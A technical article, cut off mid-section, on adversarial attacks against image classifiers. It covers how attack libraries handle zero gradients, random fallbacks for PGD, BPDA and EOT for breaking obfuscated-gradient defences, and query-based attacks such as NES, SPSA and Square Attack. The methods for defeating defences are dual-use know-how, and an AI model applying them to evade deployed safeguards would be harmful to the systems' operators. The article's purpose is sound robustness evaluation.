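IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.utils* contains a copy of CleverHans's step functions for three norms. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.optimization.gradient_processing* has functions for the same norms. Torchattacks includes the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) presents DDN, another attack of this kind. uithub's *Adversarial Survey* contains older TensorFlow attack code.

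| Code | Norm | How it turns the gradient into a step | Result if every component is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans copy | L∞ | Takes the signs | No movement, no error |
| CleverHans copy | L2 | Divides by the norm, with the squared norm kept at 10⁻¹² or more | No movement, no error |
| CleverHans copy | L1 | Moves only the pixels with the largest component, then checks that the step has length 1 | The check fails and the program stops |
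| SecML-Torch | L∞ | Takes the signs | No movement, no error |
| SecML-Torch | L2 | Divides by the norm, kept at 10⁻¹² or more | No movement, no error |
| SecML-Torch | L1 | Moves only the pixels with the largest component | No movement, no error |
| Torchattacks, FAB | L∞ | Adds 10⁻¹² to the divisor when it estimates distances | The image moves back towards the clean image |
| DDN, as published | L2 | Divides by the norm with no guard | 0/0, which gives NaN |
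| Older TensorFlow code | L2 | Divides by the norm with no guard | 0/0, which gives NaN |

The CleverHans copy also checks the length of its L2 steps, but it exempts any image whose gradient has a squared norm at or below the floor of 10⁻¹², so a zero gradient passes. Only the L1 version crashes, and a single image with a zero gradient stops the whole batch. For someone testing a model, this crash is more useful than continuing without a warning, as the other versions do.

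SecML-Torch's L1 function has a different fault. It finds the largest gradient component in the whole batch instead of in each image. At each step, only the image with that component moves, even if the others have usable gradients. Running the images one at a time avoids this.

FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. If the logits themselves have no gradient, its projection step returns zero, and the only remaining term pulls the image towards the original. With the default settings, each step removes 10% of the remaining distance, so an image that starts at a random point loses about 65% of its displacement over the default ten steps.

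The *Gradient-based attacks* page in the documentation for an older version of Foolbox states that some attacks do nothing "if the model does not have a gradient". This refers to a model that provides no gradient at all, such as one that returns only predictions. A zero gradient still counts as a gradient in the code, so the note doesn't cover that case.

### Guards also change small gradients

A guard against division by zero can also shorten steps when the gradient is small but not zero. The CleverHans copy keeps the squared norm at 10⁻¹² or more, so the norm has a floor of 10⁻⁶. SecML-Torch uses PyTorch's `normalize` function. The documentation of the equivalent R function, *nnf_normalize function*, gives the rule as v / max(‖v‖, 10⁻¹²), so its floor is a million times lower.

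The three-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 5 has a gradient norm of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ at the clean image. SecML-Torch's rule still gives a full-length L2 step, but the CleverHans rule divides by 10⁻⁶ instead of the true norm, which shrinks the step to 2.6% of its intended length. Averaging the loss over a batch makes this shrinkage more likely because it divides every image's gradient by the batch size. With 128 images, a norm of 10⁻⁵ becomes about 8 × 10⁻⁸, and the step shrinks to 8%. Summing the losses instead avoids the division by batch size.

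A test for a zero gradient can go wrong in a similar way if it uses the norm. Multiplying the classifier's logits by 15 gives a gap of 69 and a gradient of about (4.9 × 10⁻²⁸, −6.5 × 10⁻²⁸, 0). Its signs are right, and FGSM succeeds. But the squares of these components are below 10⁻⁵⁴, so 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to 0 and the computed norm is exactly 0. A fallback triggered by that norm would replace a correct direction with noise. The test should therefore use the largest absolute component.

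### A random direction in place of the gradient

Replacing a gradient with a random step is a familiar idea from neural network training. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32b*, relays a textbook's advice to take a step of ordinary length in a random direction when the gradient is infinite or NaN. A textbook page hosted by O'Reilly describes a milder version for plateaus, in which the training code adds a little noise to every gradient. When the gradient is exactly zero, only the noise remains. The page warns of undesired effects when the noise dominates.

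An occasional random step does little harm in training because there are many thousands of useful ones. An attack may have only 20 or 40 steps, and if the gradient is zero at one, it is often zero at all of them.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a paper on fast adversarial training, uses both a guard and random noise. It describes the guard as a small floor under the gradient's magnitude, which keeps the calculation stable, and the noise as scaled to the edge of the perturbation budget, which helps most when the gradient is close to zero.

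DDN is an example of an attack in which a fallback has to work. Each iteration adds a step of length α, initially 1, in the gradient's direction. It then places the image at a chosen L2 distance from the original, 5% farther than before if the last image was not adversarial and 5% closer if it was. Rony and colleagues divide the gradient by its norm because the cross-entropy gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack.

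Setting a minimum value for the divisor is not enough if the gradient is zero at the first iteration. The accumulated perturbation is still zero at that point, and the algorithm also divides by its norm when it sets the distance, which gives 0/0 again. A random direction avoids both divisions by zero. The published algorithm does not include one, so users have to check whether the code they run adds it. SecML-Torch users have to check Adversarial Library, because SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_ddn* only wraps that library's version of DDN.

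Code that draws the random direction from a standard Gaussian distribution also has to rescale it. In 3,072 dimensions, the drawn vector has a length of about 55, while an ordinary DDN step has a length of at most 1. Without rescaling, a single random step early in the attack would largely override the direction built up from real gradients.

If the gradient becomes zero later in the attack, continuing in the previous direction is often better than adding noise, because that direction came from real gradients. If DDN sets a minimum value for the divisor without adding noise, it keeps its accumulated direction and moves outwards by 5% per iteration, which doubles the distance in about 14 iterations. Attacks with momentum, which add a share of the previous gradients to each new one, also continue in their last direction if the code prevents division by zero. A plain PGD attack can do the same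 by storing the last non-zero gradient and reusing it for a few steps before using noise.

### A fallback for each image separately

This pseudocode adds a random fallback to PGD with an L∞ budget. margin(x) is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which is positive when the model misclassifies x, and β is the size of the random step.

```
for each image x0 with correct class y:
    x = x0
    best = x0
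    gradient_steps = 0
    fallback_steps = 0

    for t = 1 to T:
        g = input gradient of the loss at x

        if g contains NaN or infinity:
            record an error for this image and stop

        if max(|g|) == 0:
            d = a random choice of +1 or -1 for every pixel value
            x = x + β * d
            fallback_steps = fallback_steps + 1
        else:
            x = x + α * sign(g)
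            gradient_steps = gradient_steps + 1

        x = clip x to within ε of x0, then to [0, 1]

        if margin(x) > margin(best):
            best = x
        if margin(x) > 0 for the first time:
            record t, gradient_steps and fallback_steps

    return best, gradient_steps, fallback_steps
```

For an L2 budget, d is Gaussian noise divided by its norm, and the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε. Code that processes a whole batch needs a separate test and pair of counters for each image. Otherwise, one nonzero gradient in the batch can prevent the fallback, or one zero gradient can trigger it for every image.

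The code treats NaN as an error because a random step could hide the cause, such as a bug in the model. It chooses the best image by margin because a saturated model's cross-entropy can be 0 at every point the attack visits.

### What one random step is worth

A small step from an image changes the logit gap by roughly the dot product of the step and the gap's gradient. For an L2 step of fixed length, the change is therefore roughly proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient.

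Take a random direction u of length 1 in n dimensions and any fixed direction v, also of length 1. The distribution of u is the same in every direction, so v can be the first coordinate axis, and the cosine is then u₁. The squares of u's n components add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/n. The cosine is as often positive as negative, and in many dimensions it is close to normally distributed, so

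typical cosine = 1/√n, and average |cosine| ≈ √(2/(πn))

For a 32 × 32 colour image, n is 3,072. The typical cosine between a random L2 step and the gradient is 0.018, so the step is typically within about one degree of perpendicular to it. The average absolute cosine is 0.014, so a random step changes the gap by about 1.4% as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, and half the time in the wrong direction.

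The calculation for an L∞ step uses the signs. If the gap's gradient has components g₁ to g_n, a step of ε with the right signs changes the gap by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_n|). With random signs the contributions partly cancel, as they do with a uniform random start, and the typical change is the square root of the sum of their squares:

random change / right change = √(g₁² + … + g_n²) / (|g₁| + … + |g_n|)

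If all the gradient components are the same size, the ratio is 1/√n. The ballot images that Mahmood and colleagues studied have 40 × 50 = 2,000 pixels, so the ratio is 2.2%. If a step with the right signs would cut the gap by 20, a step with random signs would shift it by about 0.45, up or down.

The ratio is higher when a few pixels dominate the gradient, so small examples make the random fallback look more effective than it is on larger inputs. Only two pixels matter in the three-pixel classifier, so one random draw in four has both signs right. With the logits multiplied by 50, a random step of 0.04 with the right signs lowers the gap from 230 to 90. At 90, the gradient is nonzero again in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and the next PGD step changes the prediction. With 2,000 equally important pixels, the chance that a random step has even half the effect of a step with all the right signs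 is below 10⁻¹⁰⁸.

Measurements on a real network agree with this. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) plots the logits and the loss along random directions and finds that they change only slightly, while the target class's logit rises clearly along a direction that leads to an adversarial example. The paper concludes that random directions very rarely lead to adversarial examples.

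### Where the fallback helps

A random step is useful if it lands where the gradient is nonzero, because the next step will then follow the gradient. This holds even if the random direction does almost nothing to advance the attack.

At a stationary point, nearly any small random step moves the input to where the gradient is nonzero. The standard example is the KL loss at the clean image, where the random noise added at the start of the attack already solves the problem. A fallback helps only if the attack reaches another stationary point later or if its code has no random start.

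A random step can take the image off a plateau only if the plateau is narrow compared with the step. The step has to cover the distance to the plateau's edge, and in many dimensions only a small part of a random step is usually towards that edge. Suppose the only edge is a flat boundary at L2 distance h from the image, with a nonzero gradient on the far side. A random step of length α in n dimensions typically moves the image towards or away from the boundary by about α/√n. For a 3,072-value image, α has to be about 55 times h for even a one-in-six chance of crossing.

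Rounding divides the input space into flat regions where the gradient is zero. If a network rounds each pixel to the nearest of 16 levels, a random step easily moves many pixels to a different level, but the image then lies in another flat region and the attack still has no usable gradient. A better remedy is to use a different derivative for the rounding operation or an attack that does not need gradients.

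Saturation makes the loss flat over a wide region. Take a two-class model and an image with 2,000 equally important pixels and a logit gap of 110, slightly above the limit of about 104 for a non-zero 32-bit gradient. If a step with all the right signs would cut the gap by 20, one such step would restore the gradient. A random step would have to cut it by 6, more than 13 times its typical effect, and the probability of that is below 10⁻³⁹. At a gap of 104.3, a random step would succeed about a quarter of the time. The random fallback therefore helps only with images just inside the saturated region, whereas a loss on the logits works for all saturated images.

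*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) analyses training by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise when the gradients are tiny almost everywhere. It proves that training then behaves almost like a random walk without gradients, which has little chance of hitting a small target set in a limited number of steps. The theorem does not cover attacks, but an attack on a wide plateau is in much the same position, with adversarial examples or the plateau's edge as the target.

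### Small or large steps, one draw or many

A random step changes the gap in proportion to the step's size. On a plateau, a large step is therefore more likely to work than a small one, up to the limit of the budget. At a stationary point, a small step is enough, and a large one can undo progress the attack has already made.

A random step can undo considerable progress. Suppose PGD has moved every pixel to the useful edge of its range and cut the gap by 20, and the gradient then vanishes. A random step of size β moves half the pixels back by β, while the projection keeps the other half at the edge. With β = ε/10, the attack loses about 1 of the 20. With β = ε, it loses 10. A reasonable rule is to start with a small step, double it each time the gradient is still zero, and return to the small size when the gradient returns. Returning the best image found so far protects the result if a later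 step undoes the progress.

If every step is random, the final perturbation has a random sign in each pixel and changes no pixel by more than ε, however many steps the attack takes. In the example with 2,000 pixels, the typical change in the gap is therefore at most 0.45, even after 10,000 steps.

More draws help only if the attack evaluates each one and keeps the best. For random corners of the L∞ budget, the typical results in the same example are:

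| Random corners tried | Typical largest cut in the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.0 |
| One step with the right signs | 20 |

An attack can get more information from many random draws by combining them into an estimate of the gradient than by choosing one. It measures the loss on both sides of the image along each random direction, then averages the directions, weighted by the differences in loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) does this for text-recognition systems. This method also fails on a wide plateau, because the loss doesn't change between the measured points.

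### Random search

Pure random search draws independent points within the budget without using the gradient, classifies each one and stops if any is misclassified. The "Noise" attack in CleverHans draws one such point uniformly from an L∞ budget. Its documentation calls it "a weak attack" and suggests combining many runs into a random search. Uniform draws are weaker than random corners, because most pixels move by less than ε. In the example above, the best of 100,000 uniform draws would typically cut the gap by 1.1 instead of 2.0.

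An attack that finds a zero gradient at every step and takes a random step each time is an inefficient random search. Its successive points lie close together, so they cover less of the search space than independent draws would. Each step also includes a backward pass that gives no useful direction. If the attack checks only its final point, it tests just one random sample after running all its steps.

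Athalye and colleagues use random search to check gradient attacks. They suggest sampling 100,000 points or more and treat any adversarial example that the gradient attack missed as a sign of masking. Finding none is much weaker evidence that masking is absent. If the clean image in the example has a gap of 10, a step with the right signs takes it to −10, far into the wrong class, but the best of 100,000 random corners would typically still leave a gap of 8.

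Unlike a blind fallback, a random search can make steady progress if it keeps only the changes that help. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes attacks that try a random change, keep it if the attack's objective improves, and otherwise discard it. With random steps of ε/10 in the 2,000-pixel example, an average trial at first lowers the gap by about 0.018, because the attack discards the harmful half of the changes. Lowering the gap by 20 would take at least 1,100 trials, and in practice many more, because the projection cancels a growing part of each step.

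In *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2019) combine this method with the gradient. Their attack starts with the gradient's direction, rotates it in randomly chosen dimensions, and keeps the first rotation that lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. In one of their examples, FGSM fails but their attack succeeds in a direction 36.1 degrees from the gradient, which is much closer to it than a random direction would have been.

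This attack would also fail on a zero gradient. Rotating a vector of zeros gives zeros, so every candidate is the clean image, and the published algorithm stops after its first round. It needs a random starting direction or the gradient of a substitute model, which Luo and colleagues use when they have no access to the target's internals. The acceptance rule is also an obstacle on a saturated model, because the correct class's probability is exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic at every candidate and no rotation lowers it. Comparing logit gaps instead would show the small differences between candidates.

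### How a fallback can hide a failed attack

If the gradient is zero and the attack has no fallback, a tester can notice the problem because the image does not change, the logged gradient norm is zero, or the program stops with an error. A random fallback removes all of these signs and may make the attack only slightly stronger.

The gradient log is the easiest thing for a random fallback to corrupt. SecML-Torch's MNIST example uses a vanishing gradient norm to diagnose the attack's failure on the distilled network. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so if the attack had replaced each zero gradient with random signs before the logging code read it, the log would have shown an L2 norm of 28, the square root of 784, at every step. The unavailable-gradients indicator of Pintor and colleagues would miss the fault for the same reason if it read the replaced gradient. The logging code therefore has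 to read the gradient before the fallback changes it.

Comparing the returned image with the original does not reliably show whether gradients moved the search. Foolbox's current PGD attacks start from a random point by default, so they can return a changed image even if every gradient was zero. AutoAttack, as Pintor and colleagues point out, returns the initial image when it finds no adversarial example, even if the search moved a long way from it.

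Some images may also be misclassified because of the noise alone. Suppose PGD with a random fallback lowers a model's accuracy from 99% to 95% without ever meeting a non-zero gradient. The 95% measures accuracy under random noise, not robustness to PGD, and attacking with a different loss might reduce it to zero. The misclassified images still count as successful adversarial examples if they lie within the budget, but they are not evidence that the gradient attack worked.

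In an attack without a fixed budget, noise can produce a success rate of 100%. DDN moves the image 5% farther out after every failure. Starting from its usual distance of 1, it reaches 10 after about 47 failures, and at such distances noise alone may change the prediction. If the gradient becomes nonzero again there, the attack can move back towards the original image, but it may run out of iterations first. Rony and colleagues' attacks on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed a mean L2 distance of only 0.15, so a success at a distance of 8 on a similar network would suggest that noise changed the prediction.

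The counters in the pseudocode record these cases. A tester should report how many images used the fallback, what share of all steps were random, and how many images never had a gradient step. The results should list this last group separately, because the gradient attack did not test those images. The counters should also count successes that came before any gradient step separately.

A control run measures how much the gradients contributed. The tester repeats the attack with the same images, budget and number of steps, but replaces every gradient, including the non-zero ones, with random signs. If accuracy is about the same in both runs, the original attack did no better than random steps, and the tester should repair the gradient before drawing any conclusion about the model.

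## Flat, non-differentiable and random models: approximate gradients and gradient-free attacks

A random step rarely crosses a wide plateau, and a different loss cannot restore a gradient that disappears inside the network. An attacker can instead approximate the gradient or search for adversarial examples without it. The right choice depends on why the gradient is missing.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

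Athalye and colleagues distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or incorrect because an operation has no useful derivative or the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Most small changes to the pixel do not change the row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

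A stochastic gradient varies from run to run because the model makes random choices. Another of the nine defences enlarges a 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position inside a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. This gives 12,528 combinations of size and position, and an attack that uses the gradient from one combination may change the image in the wrong direction for the next.

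Gradients vanish or explode in very long computations. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model that assigns a probability to every image. Before classifying an input, it moves the input towards a more probable image. Differentiating through this optimisation is like differentiating through an extremely deep network.

A defence can combine these problems. Image quilting rebuilds the input from patches of clean images, and its choice of patches is both non-differentiable and random.

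### Replacing only the backward pass

Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to deal with shattered gradients. The attack uses the real model on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the operation that breaks the gradient with a smooth approximation. Many defences change the image only slightly, so the simplest approximation is the identity function, whose derivative is 1.

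Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest of 16 levels (0, 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 1) before the three-pixel classifier receives it. Take the image (0.48, 0.19, 0.80), where no pixel lies halfway between two levels. Ordinary PGD computes a zero gradient and never moves. With BPDA, each step works as follows:

1. Round the image, run the classifier on the result and compute the loss.
2. Differentiate the loss with respect to the rounded image. At the start this gives about (0.11, −0.15, 0).
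3. Treat the derivative of rounding as 1, which means using the same numbers as the gradient for the unrounded image.
4. Take the usual signed step and project the result back into the budget.

With a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.04, the first two pixels change like this:

| Step | Unrounded pixels | Rounded pixels | z_B with rounding | z_B without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48, 0.19 | 0.467, 0.200 | −5.6 | −4.8 |
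| 1 | 0.52, 0.15 | 0.533, 0.133 | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.11 | 0.533, 0.133 | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.58, 0.09 | 0.600, 0.067 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The second step does not change the rounded image, so the loss stays the same. But the approximate gradient still points in a useful direction, and the third step moves both pixels to new levels and changes the prediction to B. An attack that undid every step that brought no immediate gain would have stalled at step 1.

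The last column shows why the forward pass has to keep the rounding. The real model still predicts A at step 2, but an attacker who removed the rounding from both passes would count that step as a success. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the operation in both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

For a rounding function q, the PyTorch expression `x + (q(x) - x).detach()` has the value q(x) but a derivative of 1 with respect to x.

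To compute gradients through an l-level thermometer code, Athalye and colleagues replace its k-th entry with x − k/l, clipped to lie between 0 and 1, for a pixel value x. With ten levels and a pixel value of 0.66, the first six entries have a slope of 1 and the other four have a slope of 0. BPDA can also replace a differentiable operation whose derivative isn't useful. Each approximate gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than it would with exact gradients.

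### Averaging over a random defence

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with stochastic gradients by attacking the average loss. If t is one of the defence's random transformations, then

∇ₓ E[loss(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ loss(t(x))]

At each step, the attack therefore draws several transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages the results. If the transformations are also non-differentiable, the attack uses BPDA to approximate each gradient before averaging.

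Averaging matters because signed steps depend on each gradient having the correct sign. Suppose one pixel's gradient has a mean of 1 over the defence's random choices and a standard deviation of 3. If the values are normally distributed, a single draw has the correct sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 draws 85% of the time, and an average of 100 draws more than 99.9% of the time.

The averaging can also happen across steps. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) attacked the random resizing defence with a new random choice at each step. This lowered accuracy to about 1% on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 2/255. The defence's inventors had attacked a fixed set of 21 resizing patterns. When Uesato and colleagues tested the same kind of attack, accuracy was 36%. Adversarial examples made for a few fixed patterns can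 overfit to those patterns.

Averaging does not correct a gradient that is numerically wrong in every draw. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of a network, also divided by numbers close to zero, so its gradients exploded. Athalye and colleagues had to both fix this instability and average 10 gradients per step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell to 9% at an L∞ budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

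### Searching among images that the defence leaves alone

For vanishing and exploding gradients, Athalye and colleagues propose a change of variables. If a defence g processes the image before the classifier f, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g does not change:

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z

The attacker then searches over z instead of over the pixels. Since f(g(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), the backward pass can skip g altogether.

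This method suits Defense-GAN, which replaces each input with the closest image that a trained generator can produce, so the generator can serve as h. Athalye and colleagues found that the generator could produce images that closely resembled the originals but that the classifier got wrong. A perfect version of the defence would pass these images on unchanged, so its accuracy would be 0%.

The real Defense-GAN uses gradient descent to search for the closest image and does not always find it, so it altered some of these adversarial examples and made them harmless. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy is therefore partly due to errors in the defence's search, which a better attack might be able to predict.

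### Claimed and final accuracies at ICLR 2018

Several of the nine defences came with a robust accuracy that Athalye and colleagues could compare with their own result:

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack | Gradient replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | BPDA |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | BPDA |
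| Input transformations, including JPEG compression and quilting | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% | BPDA, EOT or both |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |

The L∞ budget was 0.031 in every row except input transformations, which used an L2 budget.

In the second row, adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made the model less robust. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy at the same budget without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues explain that the combined model had trained on examples from a weak attack designed for the encoding, and so had not learned to resist a stronger one. PixelDefend also failed to make an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

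Breaking one of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients required no gradient replacement. This defence, a detector that measures how an input relates to its neighbours in the data, missed high-confidence adversarial examples made for the undefended classifier. Accuracy with this detector was 5%.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training, and the new attacks did not refute the claims made for them. One of them, cascade adversarial training, was weak even without obfuscated gradients. Its claimed accuracy was only 16% at a budget of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%.

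### Estimating a gradient from random perturbations

BPDA requires the attacker to know which operation to replace and what to replace it with. Gradient-free attacks need only the model's outputs. Some of them estimate a gradient by replacing the loss f with its average over small random perturbations:

F(x) = E[f(x + σu)], where u is standard Gaussian noise

The constant σ sets the size of the perturbations. Moving x changes how much weight the average gives to each value of f, and these weights change smoothly. F therefore has a gradient even where f has none:

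∇F(x) = E[f(x + σu) · u] / σ

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate this expectation from a sample. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, evaluate the model at opposite pairs of points, which reduces the noise in the estimate. For m pairs it is

ĝ = (1 / 2σm) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

PGD then uses ĝ in place of the gradient. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Uesato and colleagues used, works almost the same way but moves each pixel by +δ or −δ at random instead of adding Gaussian noise.

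The original three-pixel classifier, without rounding, shows how random directions add up to a gradient. Let the quantity to increase be z_B, and let δ be 0.01. The direction (+1, −1, +1) changes z_B by 1.4 between the two opposite points, and dividing by 2δ gives 70. Its contribution is 70 times the direction, or (70, −70, 70). Opposite directions give the same contribution, so only four are distinct:

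| Direction | Slope along it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | −10 | −10, −10, −10 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −10 | −10, −10, 10 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 70 | 70, −70, 70 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 70 | 70, −70, −70 |

Their average is (30, −40, 0), the exact gradient. Each contribution is wrong because it gives the irrelevant third pixel as much weight as the others, but these errors cancel in the average.

### What the estimates cost

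An attack on an image with many pixels can test only a tiny share of the possible directions. For a loss that is roughly linear near the image, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about √(m/(n + m)) for m pairs and n pixel values. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so 25 pairs give a cosine of about 0.01. That is only five times the typical cosine of a single random direction, but the component along the true gradient accumulates over many steps, while the errors differ from step to step.

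Ilyas and colleagues used gradient estimates of this kind, each from 50 points with σ = 0.001, to attack an Inception v3 network on ImageNet. The attack had to make the network predict a randomly chosen target class within an L∞ budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 gradient estimates. Measuring every pixel's slope separately would have taken 536,406 queries for a single gradient.

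Uesato and colleagues compared three gradient-free methods on 100 ImageNet images, using an ordinary ResNet-50 with 75% clean accuracy and an L∞ budget of 2/255. The batch size is the number of finite-difference estimates behind each step. ZOO, the third method, estimates the slope of individual pixels. The model's remaining accuracy was:

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
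| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

A gradient-free attack with too few queries could make a model seem fairly robust even if PGD would defeat it easily. For their main tests, Uesato and colleagues used a batch size of 8,192 and up to 100 steps. Their algorithm, as written, uses two evaluations for each estimate in the batch, so an attack that runs all 100 steps needs about 1.6 million evaluations per image.

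With this much computation, SPSA defeated defences whose gradients were useless. A classifier with JPEG compression had kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against examples made for the undefended model, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. SPSA also reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%, although the computation required limited this test to 100 images. Athalye and colleagues had reduced it to 9% using BPDA with almost the same perturbation budget. BPDA and SPSA obtain their directions in entirely different ways, so their agreement is good evidence that PixelDefend offers little protection.

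SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD when the gradient was reliable. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

### Why the perturbations must be wider than the plateau

A finite-difference estimate is also zero if all the sampled points lie on the same plateau. In the rounded three-pixel example, the first pixel must move by 0.020 to reach the nearest change in its rounded level, and the second by 0.023. With δ = 0.01, SPSA's perturbations never change the rounded image, so every difference is 0 and the estimate is 0 however many directions the attack samples.

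With δ = 0.03, both pixels change level between the two opposite points. Averaging over all directions then gives about (33, −44, 0), which is slightly too large but has the right signs. More queries at the smaller δ could not have produced this result.

Gaussian smoothing depends on σ in the same way. The levels in this example are 0.067 apart. If σ is half that distance, the slope of the smoothed rounding function is within 1.5% of 1 everywhere, which nearly matches the identity derivative that BPDA assumes. If σ is a quarter of that distance, the slope varies between about 0.4 and 1.6. At σ = 0.001, the value Ilyas and colleagues used on their unrounded model, the slope is practically zero except very close to the points where the level changes, where it reaches 27.

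A large image can hide this failure. After a random start, some of its pixels will lie close to a boundary between levels. With δ = 0.001, SPSA would move about 3% of the pixels across one. The estimate would not be zero, but it would omit the other 97% of the pixels and exaggerate the effect of the 3% by a factor of about 33.

Increasing σ makes the gradient estimate less accurate on smooth models, because the average then covers points where the loss behaves differently. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* reports that the failure rate of NES on ImageNet rose from 5.1% to 22.8% when the perturbation size grew from 0.01 to 0.05. *NATTACK* (2019) finds that NES performs differently across networks and suggests that non-smooth networks make its estimates unstable. It makes sense to try several values of σ, starting near the width of any known rounding step.

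Smoothing can recover a signal even from a model that returns only a label. Ilyas and colleagues add random noise of up to 0.001 per pixel and count how often the label is the target class. The count would always be zero around an image deep inside another class, so their attack starts from an image of the target class and moves it towards the original while staying close to the boundary, where the noise does change the label. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million.

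*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* describes an attack on a text-recognition model that faced both difficulties. Each query rounds the page to 8 bits and compresses it as a JPEG file, which, according to the paper, can erase the finite-difference signal. The attack did not reach the paper's threshold for success on any of nine test pages. It also used only four random directions per step and at most 181 queries per page. For an image with a million values, four directions give a cosine of about 0.002 between the estimated and true gradients, so the failure could be due to too few queries as easily as to compression.

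Saturated probabilities can hide the signal from these attacks too. Uesato and colleagues avoided this by using the difference between logits as their loss.

### Square Attack

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a random search that does not estimate a gradient. It changes one square patch of the image at a time and keeps only the changes that improve the loss. With an L∞ budget, each colour channel in the patch moves to the upper or lower edge of its allowed range. The squares start large and shrink as the search proceeds.

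Square Attack's changes are far larger than those of a typical finite-difference estimate. Suppose a defence rounds 8-bit images to 16 levels, which lie 17/255 apart, and the budget is 8/255. Switching a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other moves it by 16/255, which changes its rounded level for 16 of every 17 starting values. An NES perturbation of 0.001, about a quarter of 1/255, would usually leave the rounded level unchanged. Square Attack can therefore make progress despite the rounding, without knowing about the defence.

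Random-search attacks such as Square Attack stall if the loss is the same at every point they try. If the model is random, a change can also appear to help only because the noise differed between queries. *Random Noise Defense* exploits this by adding noise to every query, which raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model under Square Attack by up to 23.1 percentage points. The defence is meant to stop attackers without access to the model's internals. An attacker with that access could average gradients over the noise, so the gain is not evidence of white-box robustness.

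### Transfer from a substitute model

A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on a substitute model and tries them on the target model. It needs no gradient from the target, so plateaus and non-differentiable operations in the target cannot stall it. Its success depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

This dependence can produce very misleading results. Uesato and colleagues studied a defence that had won a competition by using a denoising network to clean each image before classification. They first attacked the classifier without the denoiser, as a substitute for the full model. Although the two shared all the classifier's parameters, the full model still had 75% accuracy on the resulting ImageNet examples. Because the denoiser is differentiable, they could also run PGD through the full model, which reduced its accuracy to 0%.

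Making the target model predict a particular wrong class is harder still. Ilyas and colleagues cite an attack on a commercial image classifier in which only 18% of such examples transferred, even though the attackers created them using several substitute models at once.

But a successful transfer is direct evidence of vulnerability. Adversarial examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the thermometer-encoded model's accuracy to 67%, while its inventors' white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%. This result was available before anyone applied BPDA to the model.

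### The dispute over CLEVER

Useless gradients can also mislead methods that do not run an attack. CLEVER estimates how far an image can move before its predicted class could change to a given target class. Let g(x) be the predicted class's logit minus the target's, and let L be the largest norm of g's gradient within distance R of the image x₀. For an L2 distance, g can fall by at most L for each unit of distance, so the prediction cannot change to the target within

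r = min(g(x₀) / L, R)

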